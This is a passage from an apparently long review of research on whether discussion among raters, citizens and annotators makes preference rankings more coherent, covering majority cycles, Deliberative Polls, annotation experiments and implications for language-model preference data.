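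The model also lets people report ties, as some preference scales do, and ties weaken Black's result. Suppose nine raters place the answers on the line A, B, C. Four like A best and are indifferent between B and C; three rank B first, then C, then A; and two like C best and are indifferent between A and B. Along the line, no one's ranking rises again after falling, yet A beats B by four to three, B beats C by three to two, and C beats A by five to four. Such cycles can't occur if rankings meet the stricter condition of being single-plateaued, which means that options may tie for first place but every step away from that top group is a step down. Rafiee Rad and Roy argue that the case for meta-agreement doesn't carry over to single-plateaued rankings. A rater can accept that the choice is about risk and still have no preference between two answers that are both too risky.

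Discussion usually brought the simulated groups closer to single-plateaued rankings. But when participants were strongly attached to their own views, discussion tended to create incoherent majorities. Both results held whether or not the participants reached meta-agreement.

A replication without ties shows how discussion can cause a cycle. For a master's thesis, *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, Sahrani (2025) ran the model with 51 voters and three options. No cycles remained when b was below about 0.73. Under the distance measure described above, some groups that started without a cycle ended with one when b was between roughly 0.73 and 0.85.

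The formula accounts for this, with thresholds close to the ones Sahrani observed. When b is below 0.75, listeners move whenever they hear a ranking that differs from their own on two or more pairs. The three rankings in a cycle differ from one another on exactly two pairs, so the cycle cannot last. When b is between 0.75 and 0.83, listeners respond only to the exact reverse of their own ranking. Discussion then stops once no two people hold opposite rankings, so it can stop with the group split among ABC, BCA and CAB, which form a cycle. Above 0.83, nobody moves. The other two distance measures did not produce new cycles in Sahrani's runs, so the exact range means little for real raters. Still, it seems that discussion can make a group less coherent when people give way only to those who disagree with them most.

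Who speaks first also matters. Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy's *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation* uses a version of the same model. In groups of three, the first speaker's starting ranking was at least as close to the group's final ranking as anyone else's 54 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for members who neither spoke first nor carried the most weight. The first speaker has this advantage because everyone later announces an opinion that has already shifted. The advantage was much smaller, but still present, when people gave their own views at least half the weight. It also tended to be larger in groups whose rankings became more coherent, so part of the gain in coherence may come from following whoever happened to speak first. A panel of three could largely avoid this by having everyone write down a ranking before anyone speaks.

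In an earlier model, discussion could make cycles less common, but it also reduced the variety of rankings. *Nature and statistics of majority rankings in a dynamical model* (Columbu, De Martino and Giansanti, 2007) simulated 1,001 voters who each consulted everyone with a sufficiently similar ranking and adopted that group's majority ranking, provided it contained no cycle. With five options and no interaction, the electorate's majorities were free of cycles in about 54 per cent of runs. This rose to 90 per cent when voters consulted anyone who disagreed with them on up to 80 per cent of pairs. With four options, interaction did not make cycles less common. With more than five options, only about a tenth of the possible rankings remained at the 80 per cent threshold.

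Consulting everybody removed no more cycles than consulting nobody. If the whole electorate's majorities contained a cycle, voters had no majority ranking to adopt, and if they didn't, everyone adopted the same one. *Iterative Deliberation via Metric Aggregation* (Ben Zvi, Leizerovich and Talmon, 2021) presents another model, in which all voters take small steps towards the current winner of a vote. Whenever this process settles, the voters are unanimous. Unanimity rules out a cycle, but it also removes the minority's preferences from the data.

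These models simulate something closer to conformity than to deliberation, because people respond to other people's rankings and never to their reasons. Rafiee Rad and colleagues acknowledge this omission. The results are still useful for interpreting real discussions, because if imitation alone can raise S, a rise in S after a discussion does not show that anyone was persuaded.

Sahrani also tried to model meta-agreement directly. In this version, voters have opinions on a set of policies, as well as beliefs about where each candidate stands on them, and both drift towards a weighted average of what the other voters think. Cycles became rarer, and S rose quickly before levelling off. But when Sahrani compared the model with data on 247 people who had taken part in a real deliberation, the model predicted individuals' final opinions less well than assuming that nobody had changed their mind.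 Real people converged less than the simulated ones, so the model probably exaggerates how much discussion makes rankings more coherent.

### Can model answers lie on one line?

Answers from a language model differ in accuracy, tone, length and safety, and there is no obvious reason why all four would put the answers in the same order. Raters don't need to use the same line for every prompt, since a cycle arises among answers to the same prompt. They could judge medical answers by risk and jokes by length. But finding a line that fits the raters' rankings quickly gets harder as answers are added, because a given line fits four of the six possible rankings of three answers but only 128 of the 40,320 rankings of eight.

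Preferences also follow a different pattern for each attribute. Nearly everyone wants more accuracy, so raters who agree on the facts should agree on the order. Length and tone are matters of taste. One rater may want two sentences and another two pages, but single-peaked rankings are plausible for each attribute taken alone. Safety often trades off against usefulness, which is the kind of opposition that Ottonelli and Porello require. The difficulty arises when raters combine these attributes into one ranking.

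Suppose three raters agree completely about how three answers compare on accuracy, tone and brevity.

| Answer | Accuracy | Tone | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Y | Worst | Best | Middle |
| Z | Middle | Worst | Best |

If each rater cares about a different attribute, their rankings are XZY, YXZ and ZYX. Y beats X, X beats Z and Z beats Y, each by two to one. This cycle occurs even though the raters share every relevant belief, because they disagree about which attribute matters most.

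Under fairly mild assumptions, a majority cycle cannot occur when raters compare answers on only two attributes, such as accuracy and brevity. Suppose an odd number of raters agree on each answer's two scores, and each rater ranks the answers by the sum of those scores, with a personal weight on accuracy. For any two answers, the raters who prefer the more accurate one are those whose weight is above some cut-off. The rater with the median weight is therefore always in the majority, so the majority ranking is the same as that rater's ranking. This holds even if the raters' preferences are not single-peaked. So a discussion that narrowed the choice to two attributes and settled how the answers scored on each would be enough to prevent a cycle.

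A developer could instead ask raters to judge each attribute separately. In the table above, the three raters would then agree on accuracy, tone and brevity, so the data would contain no disagreement. But the developer would still have to combine the judgements, and with equal weights the three answers would tie. The raters' disagreement is about how to weight the attributes. If the developer sets the weights privately, the data will look coherent because the raters did not vote on that question.

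When raters have different ideals for qualities such as length and tone, Black's theorem can establish a winning length and a winning tone, but not a winning answer. There may be no available answer with both, and even if there is one, a majority may still prefer another.

Separate judgements on each attribute show a developer where discussion is likely to help. If raters disagree about accuracy, someone has probably missed something, and an exchange of reasons could correct it. If they agree on every attribute but still rank the answers differently, they need to discuss the weights. To do that, they must see all the answers together, but preference data usually come in pairs. *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (2025) models groups that discuss just two options at a time, with the more strongly committed members more likely to carry the decision. Such a group may reach a sensible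 verdict on its own pair, but if other groups handle the other pairs, each may settle on a different dimension, and their verdicts can still form a cycle.

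## Did people's rankings become more coherent after they deliberated?

In most public deliberations that researchers have measured, people's rankings became somewhat more coherent, mainly on issues that few participants had thought much about before. However, the main study did not show discussion removing a majority cycle, because every issue in it already had a Condorcet winner.

### How a Deliberative Poll works

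Much of the evidence comes from Deliberative Polls, a format associated with the political scientist James Fishkin. Organisers interview a random sample of the public and ask each person to rank several policies. They then invite the sample to a weekend event. Those who accept receive a briefing document with arguments for and against each policy. At the event, participants discuss the policies in randomly assigned small groups. Moderators keep the discussion civil and make sure everyone takes part, but don't steer the group towards any option or towards consensus. The groups also prepare questions for a panel of experts and policymakers with competing views, who answer them in front of all the participants. At the end, participants rank the policies again.

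These events can be large. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) describes one that brought together more than 500 registered voters from across the United States. Between their first and second sets of answers, participants read the briefing, talk to their families, hear from experts and argue with strangers over lunch, and any of these could change a ranking.

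### Thirteen issues, before and after

List and colleagues compared rankings from nine Deliberative Polls, each with 132 to 343 participants. Six were for electricity companies in Texas, and participants ranked ways to meet demand, such as conservation or new wind and solar plants. In three of those six, they also ranked broader goals, such as low cost and a clean environment. The other polls covered the Australian head of state, the British monarchy, and two local issues in New Haven, Connecticut: the airport and the sharing of property-tax revenue between towns.

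Across the thirteen issues, S (proximity to single-peakedness), the share of people whose rankings fit the best common line, rose by 0.101 on average. That is about ten more people in a group of a hundred. The increase depended on salience, meaning how much public attention an issue had already received.

| Salience | Issues | Options | Mean S before | Mean S after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
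| Low | Six on electricity policies, one on tax sharing | 4 | 0.486 | 0.627 | +0.141 |
| Moderate | Three on electricity goals | 4 or 5 | 0.308 | 0.424 | +0.116 |
| High | Airport, Australian head of state, British monarchy | 3 | 0.751 | 0.745 | −0.006 |

List and colleagues suggest that everyday discussion had already given structure to people's rankings on the high-salience issues, so the weekend could add little. Their figures only weakly support this. S cannot fall as low with three options as with four, so they also calculated how far S was along the range from its minimum to 1 for each issue. On that scale the high-salience issues started only slightly higher, at 0.268 compared with 0.229 for the low-salience ones. On the British monarchy, S started at about its minimum and stayed there. People may be less ready to change their rankings on familiar issues. Salience may also not be the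 cause, since all three high-salience issues had three options and all seven low-salience issues had four.

The rise did not come from people agreeing on what to choose. List and colleagues measured substantive agreement by adding up the squares of each option's share of first choices, which gives 1 if everyone has the same favourite. This index fell by 0.046 on average and rose on only four issues. In the poll for the Texas company SWEPCO, 69 per cent of those who named a favourite policy chose new wind or solar plants before deliberating. Afterwards, 51 per cent chose conservation and 29 per cent chose wind or solar. Agreement fell from 0.519 to 0.369, while S rose from 0.405 to 0.556.

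S rose most among people who ended the weekend well informed. On the ten issues with enough factual questions to test this, it rose by 0.147 among participants with high final scores and by 0.052 among the rest. On the high-salience issues, it rose by 0.081 in the well-informed group and fell by 0.106 in the other. List and colleagues take the overall pattern as evidence that learning, not just copying leaders, helped produce the structure. That seems plausible for electricity planning in Texas, where few people would have known any leader's ranking. But participants weren't randomly assigned to be well informed, and people who follow an issue closely are also most likely to know what the leaders think.

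### Some of the rise came from people who had no favourite before

S is a share of the whole sample, including people who gave no clear ranking. In the SWEPCO poll, 149 of the 232 participants named a single favourite policy before the weekend, and 224 did afterwards. The number whose rankings fitted the best line rose from 94 to 129. That number rose from 41 to 56 per cent of the whole sample, but fell from 63 to 58 per cent of the people who named a favourite.

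The same recalculation for all thirteen issues reduces the average rise from 0.101 to about 0.05. The rise disappears in four of the six polls on electricity policies, but most of it remains for electricity goals and for tax sharing in New Haven. These figures are rough, because someone with two tied favourites can still count as single-peaked. Still, a good part of the published effect seems to come from people forming a ranking for the first time, rather than from existing rankings coming to fit the same ordering of options along a line.

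Raters who produce preference data usually have to pick an answer even when they have no view. If the 83 people without a favourite in the SWEPCO poll had ranked the four policies at random, about a third would have fitted the line by chance, and S would have risen by about 0.04 instead of 0.15.

### The best line can change

S is hard to test statistically because researchers choose the line after seeing the rankings. Nobody knows how much S would vary from one sample to another, so List and colleagues estimated its standard errors as if the line were fixed. With those standard errors, and if changes in S are normally distributed, the rise would be statistically significant on nine of the thirteen issues. Choosing the line afterwards also inflates S in small groups. On the New Haven airport, S was 0.77 for the whole sample but 0.80 and 0.82 for its two halves, which is possible only because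 each half had its own best line.

On eight issues, the best line changed between the two measurements, which can make S fall even when participants are moving towards a new shared view. Before the Australian poll, the best line put a directly elected president between the Queen and a president appointed by parliament. Afterwards, the appointed president was in the middle. Some of the less informed participants kept rankings that fitted only the old line, and S fell from 0.828 to 0.776.

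Of the nine polls, List and colleagues report comparison groups only for the Australian one. Neither the best line nor the majority's choice changed among 227 people who had skipped the weekend, or in a fresh sample of 3,439 people. Among participants, the majority's choice switched from the elected president to the appointed one. People who decline such a weekend may differ from those who accept, but the contrast is hard to explain by events in the news.

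### No observed cycle disappeared

All thirteen issues had a Condorcet winner both before and after deliberation. On issues with three options, this rules out a majority cycle. On issues with four or five, the losing options could still form a cycle, and List and colleagues do not report whether any did. They show that rankings moved towards a structure that makes cycles less likely, but not that discussion removed an existing cycle.

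Condorcet winners also seem to be common without a deliberative weekend. *Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies* (2014) analysed a Finnish crowdsourcing exercise in which 38 of 41 topics had one. If preference data are similar, preventing cycles among the top options would rarely help much. But these were large groups ranking policies, and chance affects panels of three raters more.

Deliberation had a more visible effect on which option won. The Condorcet winner changed on eight of the thirteen issues, including all three on electricity goals. A developer who introduced discussion to make the data more coherent could well train the model towards different answers.

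### The New Haven experiment

A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the discussions caused the change. To test whether they did, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues ran an experiment within the March 2002 New Haven poll, reported in *Disaggregating Deliberation’s Effects*. They randomly assigned eight small groups to discuss the airport on Saturday morning and tax sharing in the afternoon, and another eight to do the reverse. Everyone discussed both issues again on Sunday. The 132 participants gave their rankings by telephone before the event, then on paper after the first session and again at the end.

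On tax sharing, S rose in each half of the sample mainly when that half discussed the issue.

| S for tax sharing | Before the event | After the first session | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax sharing first | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Airport first | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.84 |

Both halves had received the briefing, talked at home and switched from telephone to paper, so none of these explains why one rose by 0.31 and the other by 0.07. (The working paper's text gives the larger rise as 0.21, but its table gives 0.31.) In each half, the winning option also changed from state incentives for sharing to voluntary agreements between towns during the period when that half discussed the issue.

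The gap between the two rises is about twice its standard error if we treat the before and after scores as independent. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the standard errors treat participants as independent, but members of a small group influence one another. The later rise in the airport-first half makes chance a less likely explanation.

Discussing the airport made little difference to S, which rose from 0.80 to 0.81 during the first session in the half that discussed it and from 0.82 to 0.88 in the half that didn't. The local newspaper had run 74 articles on airport expansion in the previous year but mentioned revenue sharing only seven times. The published version, *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), adds that in List and colleagues' data, S tended to rise less on issues participants already knew more about (a correlation of −0.59).

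Tax sharing was a favourable case, since its four options run naturally from no sharing, through voluntary and state-encouraged sharing, to compulsory sharing, and its rise in S was the largest of the thirteen. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of discussion from that of listening to experts, because each session included both. In the half that discussed tax sharing first, correct answers to two factual questions about it rose from 24 to 64 per cent, compared with 27 to 34 per cent in the other half. Participants could have learned those facts from the experts alone. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* cites only one other experiment, from 2022, that separates the parts of a Deliberative Poll, so it remains fairly open how much discussion itself contributes.

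### Later tests measured something else

Direct replications of the work on single-peakedness are hard to find. The largest body of later field evidence uses the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures whether people's preferences match their reasons. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2024) applied the index to 19 forums lasting one to four days.

Participants sort about 20 to 40 statements about an issue by how much they agree with them, and then rank the policy options. For each pair of participants, the researchers calculate one correlation between their views on the statements and another between their rankings. The index is high when the two correlations are similar. The more reasons two people share, the more alike their rankings should be.

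In one case, twelve Australians discussed a road through the Daintree rainforest. At first they agreed on many of the considerations but not on what to do, and the index was −0.07. By the end, their rankings were more consistent with the considerations they shared, and the index had risen to 0.49.

The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums. Two of the studies had control groups that only completed the surveys. In Uppsala, Sweden, the index fell from 0.40 to 0.28 in the control group and rose in both deliberating groups, from 0.34 to 0.53 and from 0.43 to 0.67. The other study, of an Australian citizens' jury on genome editing, is less persuasive. The jury's index rose from 0.34 to 0.47, but the control group's went from 0.43 to 0.45, so the jurors may only have caught up.

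A higher index means that people's disagreements over rankings more closely match their disagreements over the underlying reasons, which makes them easier to interpret, but it doesn't mean that majority cycles are less likely. In the painkiller example, each pair of raters has rankings with a correlation of −0.5. If each pair's views on the underlying reasons also had a correlation of −0.5, the index would be at its maximum and the majority cycle would still be there.

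The index fell in some forums. It dropped from 0.14 to 0.02 in the Australian Citizens' Parliament, and by less in a stakeholder group on biobanks and a forum in Valsamoggia, Italy. Niemeyer and colleagues found that the index rose more when forums began with group building, such as having participants work out their own rules for the discussion. Overall, the index rose no more in longer forums than in shorter ones.

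Veri and Niemeyer (2025), in *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations*, added three Swiss forums and looked for combinations of features associated with success or failure. Of the 22 forums, 14 had a statistically significant rise and one a significant fall. Long forums did well when they had group building, no vote and little influence on policy. One combination associated with poor results was a short forum with a vote, no group building and little influence on policy. This sounds like a rating session, but it accounts for only about an eighth of the poor results. The main example is Valsamoggia, where an improvised vote cut the discussion short.

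Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, studied how people's views moved relative to one another in two online Deliberative Polls with 7,871 participants across 32 countries. For each question, they measured how far participants kept the same order, from most in favour to most against. Deliberation changed that order more than answering surveys alone did on 97 per cent of questions in one poll and 93 per cent in the other. So participants did not all shift by the same amount in the same direction. But this measure does not show whether their rankings became more or less coherent.

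### From a weekend to a few minutes

Rating work is very different from a Deliberative Poll. In New Haven, participants received a briefing, then spent about half a day on four short policy options, with a further session on Sunday. Experts were available to answer questions. A rater may have a few minutes for a pair of long answers, and thousands more pairs to rate. At half a day each, 10,000 prompts would take one panel 5,000 days. None of the forums lasted less than a day, so they provide no evidence about the effect of a ten-minute discussion.

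Raters have probably never thought about the issues in most prompts, so these prompts are closer to tax sharing than to the monarchy. The published gains were largest on such low-salience issues, which is some reason to expect gains among raters too. Prompts about abortion or immigration would be more like the high-salience issues, on which S did not rise.

Model answers vary in several ways at once, so the electricity goals are a better comparison for them than tax sharing. The goals, which included low cost, a clean environment and reliable supply, did not fall along an obvious line, yet S rose in all three polls. In the two polls where participants ranked five goals, S reached only 0.362 and 0.330, meaning that about two-thirds of participants still had rankings that did not fit the best available line after a weekend of deliberation.

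Developers could save time by having raters discuss a type of prompt, such as medical questions, once and then judge individual answers alone. This would work only if the gain in coherence carried over to answers the raters had not discussed. In New Haven, spending a morning discussing the airport did little to make people's rankings on tax sharing more coherent, so practice in deliberating was not enough by itself. Two questions about medicines have far more in common than an airport and a property tax, but the polls did not test whether a shared line carries over between similar cases.

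## Do annotators who discuss give better labels than annotators who work alone?

On hard questions with a known right answer, annotators who exchange reasons usually give more accurate labels than annotators who work alone. In the experiments behind this finding, people discussed each item for minutes, which is closer to rating work than a weekend-long Deliberative Poll is. The experiments are less informative about coherence because most of them offered only two labels for each item, and a majority cycle needs at least three options.

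### Arguing in writing

Annotators normally work apart so that one person's mistakes don't spread to the others, but this also keeps insights from spreading. *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) tested a way for annotators to argue in writing without being online at the same time.

The task was to decide whether a sentence shows that a named person lived in a named place. Written guidelines determine the correct answer, sometimes in ways people don't expect. Holding national office counts as having lived in the country, but working in a city doesn't count as having lived there. For a sentence that mentioned Bush and his secretary of state, the correct answer was that Bush lived in the United States, because the sentence implies that he led the country.

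On ten hard sentences, 116 annotators chose an answer, wrote a justification, and then read someone else's justification for the opposite answer before deciding whether to switch. They were right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for another 51 annotators who only chose an answer.

More than half of that difference existed before anyone read a counter-argument. In the three-step group, 66 per cent of first answers were already correct, perhaps because having to justify each answer made people more careful with the next. If so, a developer could get part of the benefit by asking raters who work alone to write down their reasons.

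Counter-arguments can also do harm. In an early prototype, almost as many annotators gave up a correct answer after reading a bad argument as corrected a wrong one after reading a good argument. Drapeau and colleagues therefore looked for annotators who were harder to fool, and found that they could identify them fairly well by applying a readability formula to the justifications they wrote on practice questions. Annotators whose justifications were relatively complex went from 63 to 78 per cent correct when they could reconsider. The counter-arguments in this experiment came from the most accurate annotators in an earlier run. Identifying those people requires an answer key, which a developer doesn't have for a question such as how blunt an assistant should be.

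Drapeau and colleagues then compared the full procedure, restricted to annotators who passed the readability test, with independent labelling on the same budget. Across 20 hard sentences, the full procedure reached 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 58 per cent for a simple majority vote and 64 per cent for a statistical method that gives more weight to annotators who seem reliable. These figures come from simulations that repeatedly drew annotators from two pools, of 37 and 68 people.

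Hiring more independent annotators barely helped after the first three or four. If most annotators misread a guideline in the same way, adding votes makes the wrong answer more certain to win, the reverse of Condorcet's result about large majorities. In a discussion, someone who has read the guideline correctly may persuade the others instead of being outvoted.

However, the choice of sentences was flawed because the correct answer to all 20 was yes. Anything that made annotators more likely to say yes would have raised their accuracy, whether or not it improved their understanding of the guidelines.

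### Sorting disagreements instead of settling them

A year later, Joseph Chee Chang, Saleema Amershi and Ece Kamar took a different approach in a system called Revolt. Annotators first vote on each item. If they disagree, they explain their votes, and annotators then use the explanations to sort the disputed items into categories. Afterwards, the developer decides which label to give each category.

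Suppose annotators labeling pictures of cats disagree about whether cartoon cats count. Further discussion is a poor way to settle this, because the answer depends on what the developer wants the labels for. With Revolt, the developer learns that cartoon cats are a separate category and can make one decision about all of them. Preference data contain similar cases. If raters disagree about whether an assistant should give drug doses to a user who hasn't stated an age, knowing about the disagreement may be more useful to the developer than having the raters resolve it.

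### Arguing live

A written counter-argument has to be general because its author doesn't know what the reader is thinking. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2019) replaced written counter-arguments with live chat between two annotators who had given different answers. Annotators could talk with several partners in turn, so someone who had changed their mind could go on to persuade people they had previously agreed with.

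The main test reused the 20 MicroTalk sentences and added three more. Live discussion raised annotators' accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for one-shot written counter-arguments. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.014), but the written group had only 12 people, compared with 38 in the discussion group.

Chen and colleagues also read the chats to find out why people had changed their answers. In the sentence task, they attributed 79 per cent of the changes to a convincing argument, 18 per cent to learning something about the rules, and 3 per cent to agreeing on what a concept meant.

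In a second task, annotators saw a list of seven to ten words and had to find the one related to a "positive" clue but to none of the "negative" clues. In a practice example, the candidates were *business*, *card* and *knot*, the positive clues were *suit* and *tie*, and the negative clues were *corporation* and *speed*. The answer is *card*, because a business is related to a corporation and a knot is a unit of speed.

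Accuracy on this task rose from 66.7 to 98.8 per cent, or from 56 to 83 correct answers out of 84 (12 annotators answering seven questions each). The study had no comparison group, and its puzzles were close to ideal for discussion, unlike most pairs of chatbot answers. They were hard to solve but easy to check once somebody pointed out the link, and the researchers had made sure that each had a single best answer.

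Discussion may also teach people to label later items better on their own. This would matter to a developer who wanted raters to discuss one type of prompt and then work alone. Chen and colleagues gave annotators four new sentences to label at the end. Annotators who had discussed earlier items were right 73.9 per cent of the time, compared with 69.3 per cent for those who had seen written counter-arguments and 66.7 per cent for those who had done neither. The order is encouraging, but the differences were not statistically significant.

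Chen and colleagues would reserve discussion for difficult test sets and high-stakes decisions. For ordinary training data, they suggest that collecting a larger number of noisy labels may be cheaper. This advice is sensible when the noise is random, because random errors tend to cancel out as the data grow, but collecting more labels doesn't remove shared misreadings or majority cycles.

### Was it the discussion that helped?

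Annotators who discuss an item also look at it twice and learn that someone disagrees with them. Either of these could improve their answers even if they exchanged no reasons. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) reports the experiment that best separates these possible causes.

The 316 people recruited for the discussion condition were given one of two tasks. In the relation task, annotators judged whether a sentence showed that a person had lived or died in a place. The 40 sentences came from the MicroTalk research. In the sarcasm task, annotators judged whether an Amazon product review was sarcastic. This task used 40 reviews on which five earlier annotators had split three to two.

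The procedure had four stages, which started an hour apart:

1. Annotators labelled ten items alone. They stated their confidence, highlighted the words that supported their choice, and guessed whether other people would disagree and why.
2. The system put them into groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. Under pseudonyms such as "Joyful Joliot", each group member had to post at least one comment explaining their label.
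3. Everyone read the comments and posted at least one more. Each person then gave a final label privately. They could choose either of the original labels or a third option, "irresolvable".
4. The group members saw one another's final labels and wrote about why they had or hadn't agreed.

Annotators chose their final labels privately, so nobody could wait to see what the others chose. The "irresolvable" option let them stop arguing without pretending to agree, although they were also told to expect a bonus if their whole group chose the correct answer.

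Two smaller groups did the same labelling without discussion. In one, 26 people saw how the others in their group had voted and could then change their labels. In the other, 24 people just looked at each item a second time.

Annotators' labels after discussion were significantly more accurate than the original labels and those of both comparison groups. Seeing the votes or taking a second look made no detectable difference. This matters for preference data because showing raters a tally of votes is much cheaper than getting them to talk.

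The figure of 316 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Schaekermann and colleagues could measure accuracy only on the 25 relation sentences with known answers, and the statistical test covers about 119 individual scores across the four sets of labels. With comparison groups of 26 and 24, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit from seeing the votes. The researchers also excluded any label that an annotator had changed to "irresolvable". If annotators used that option for the hardest sentences, the remaining labels would look more accurate than the originals even if no one had corrected a mistake.

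The experiment also had no group that wrote comments without reading anyone else's, so it can't show how much of the improvement Schaekermann and colleagues found came from writing comments alone. In MicroTalk, annotators who had to justify their answers did better even before they saw a counter-argument, and the same effect may explain some of the improvement here. It seems unlikely to explain all of it, since annotators said they changed their minds when others pointed out details they had overlooked or assumptions they had made.

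### Which disagreements survived discussion?

Schaekermann and colleagues counted a disagreement as resolved if everyone in the group ended up choosing the same one of the two labels. They then examined 308 group discussions to see what distinguished resolved cases from unresolved ones. A third of the discussions were between just two people because one of the three members had dropped out.

Annotators were less likely to resolve a disagreement when they attributed it to a subjective case, a fuzzy definition, or contradictory evidence in the text.

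| Source of disagreement | How much lower the odds of resolution were if everyone in the group named it, compared with no one |
|---|---|
| Subjective case | About 9 times |
| Contradictory evidence | About 4 times |
| Fuzzy definition | About 4 times |

The table converts the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model into odds. Annotators named the source of each disagreement after discussing it, so a group that had just failed to agree may have called the case subjective for that reason. The table therefore doesn't establish that discussion settles factual disagreements and leaves subjective ones unresolved.

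The results for the two tasks support this caution, because they suggest that people can agree on questions that have no clear answer. Annotators initially disagreed more about sarcasm than about relations, as expected. But after adjustment for the other factors, groups were if anything more likely to resolve a sarcasm case than a relation case, though the difference was not statistically significant.

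Schaekermann and colleagues could also check whether groups that agreed had chosen the right label on the relation sentences with known answers. These groups were more likely to be right when members blamed the disagreement on missing context. That fits the task, because the guidelines told annotators not to fill gaps with their own guesses, and another member could remind them of this. Groups were less likely to be right when members thought the case needed expertise. For example, three people who don't know the safe dose of a painkiller may well become confident in an answer without learning the correct dose.

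Groups whose members all wrote similar amounts were less likely to agree and, when they did agree, less likely to be right. One explanation is that someone who knows the answer tends to write more than the others, who then have little to add. Organisers of deliberation normally try to get everyone to take part equally. This makes sense when the aim is to hear every perspective, but it may not be the quickest way to find a fact that only one person knows.

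### Specialists who argue until they agree

Medical researchers have long had to decide what to do when the experts who label their data disagree. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists independently graded 1,958 photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, on a five-step scale. They then discussed every image on which they had disagreed until they reached a consensus.

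The researchers treated the consensus as the correct grade and measured what share of cases of moderate or worse disease had been caught earlier. Individual specialists had caught between 74.4 and 82.1 per cent, and a majority vote of the three caught 88.1 per cent. The remaining 11.9 per cent were identified only through discussion.

This comparison is partly circular. The same three specialists produced both sets of grades, and the majority vote was judged against the consensus, so it could not score higher. If one forceful specialist had talked the others into seeing disease that wasn't there, a correct majority vote would have been counted as an error.

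Some evidence from outside the discussion suggests that the consensus grades were better. Krause and colleagues trained an AI model to detect the disease, mostly on other people's grades, and then gave it sharper images. Its detection of mild or worse disease improved by only about 1 per cent when measured against the specialists' majority vote, but its score against the consensus rose from 0.952 to 0.984, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sharper images should bring the model's results closer to the grades if the grades reflect what is in the picture. The test was not completely independent of the discussion, because the researchers had used consensus grades for a different set of images to adjust the model's settings.

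The specialists' accounts of what they argued about are at least as useful as the scores. Some disagreements came from errors, such as mistaking dust on the lens for a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Others arose because the official definitions left the boundaries between grades unclear. Many of the disagreements disappeared after the specialists worked out more precise boundaries. They also discovered that, for a related condition, some of them had been flagging deposits within two disc diameters when the protocol set the limit at one. A majority vote would have mixed labels made under the two rules without anyone noticing.

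This is close to what List calls meta-agreement. The specialists first had to agree on what they were measuring. Unlike raters with different values, they had no reason to keep their own definitions once they noticed the difference.

Krause and colleagues had specialists discuss only the 3,737 images used to adjust their model and the 1,958 used to test it. The model learned from more than 1.6 million images with ordinary grades, made without discussion. A developer of language models could similarly have raters deliberate on the test set for a reward model and label most of the preference data independently. That would show more reliably which reward model was better, but it wouldn't remove cycles from the training data.

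### Many small groups, or one vote?

Discussion makes the errors of people in the same group less independent, which reduces the benefit of pooling their answers. One solution is to keep the groups apart. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2018), people discussed general-knowledge questions face to face in small groups and agreed on answers. Combining the answers of a few groups gave more accurate results than pooling the answers of a large crowd of individuals. People could correct one another during discussion, and because the groups were separate, their errors were still independent and could cancel out.

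The researchers limit this conclusion to questions that have easily checked answers and give nobody a reason to vote strategically. Raters with a stake in how an assistant behaves might have such a reason. Still, the design is easy to copy, and on this evidence a developer with 30 raters would do better to form several separate panels than to put everyone in one conversation.

A more recent experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), found no benefit from human discussion. Participants chose which of two statements about a scientific or technological development was true and said how confident they were. One pair concerned whether a European laboratory had set a record for energy from nuclear fusion. Participants then read a debate in which two AI models argued for opposite statements, and answered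 again.

Reading the debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent in the basic version of the experiment. A conversation with a single AI model that argued for only one of the statements did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, but participants became much more confident. This fits the idea that people should receive balanced information before making a judgement.

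Human judges did best with weighted voting, in which more confident people's votes count for more. Accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before they read the AI debate to 65.3 per cent afterwards. But the judges did not discuss the debate with each other. After the experiment, the researchers sorted participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three.

Weighting votes by confidence also helped only a little. It gave the right answer in 47 groups, compared with 45 (62.5 per cent) for an ordinary majority vote. Even the advantage of voting over individual judgement is roughly what you would expect from arithmetic. If three people are each right 60 per cent of the time and make independent errors, their majority will be right about 65 per cent of the time.

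In another version, 127 participants then discussed the question with one to three other people for three to ten minutes. A coordinator encouraged everyone to contribute, and nobody had to agree.

| Stage | Correct |
|---|---|
| Before the AI debate | 52.0% |
| After reading the debate | 63.0% |
| After discussing it with other people | 62.2% |

Discussion changed very few answers. Six people moved from the wrong answer to the right one and seven moved the other way. But discussion raised the average confidence of people who had started with a false belief about the general topic from 62.8 to 68.2 on a 100-point scale, while their accuracy stayed at 48 per cent.

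Carro and colleagues tested forced consensus only with AI judges. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were right 51.1 per cent of the time before the debate, and 50.0 per cent at the end if they could deliberate without having to agree. In other panels, which had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent during deliberation. Most of this drop occurred in panels where two of the three judges had initially been instructed to hold the true belief. Deliberation helped panels of seven judges drawn from five models, whose accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. These results are a reason to be wary of forced consensus, but copies of one model with assigned beliefs are a poor substitute for human raters.

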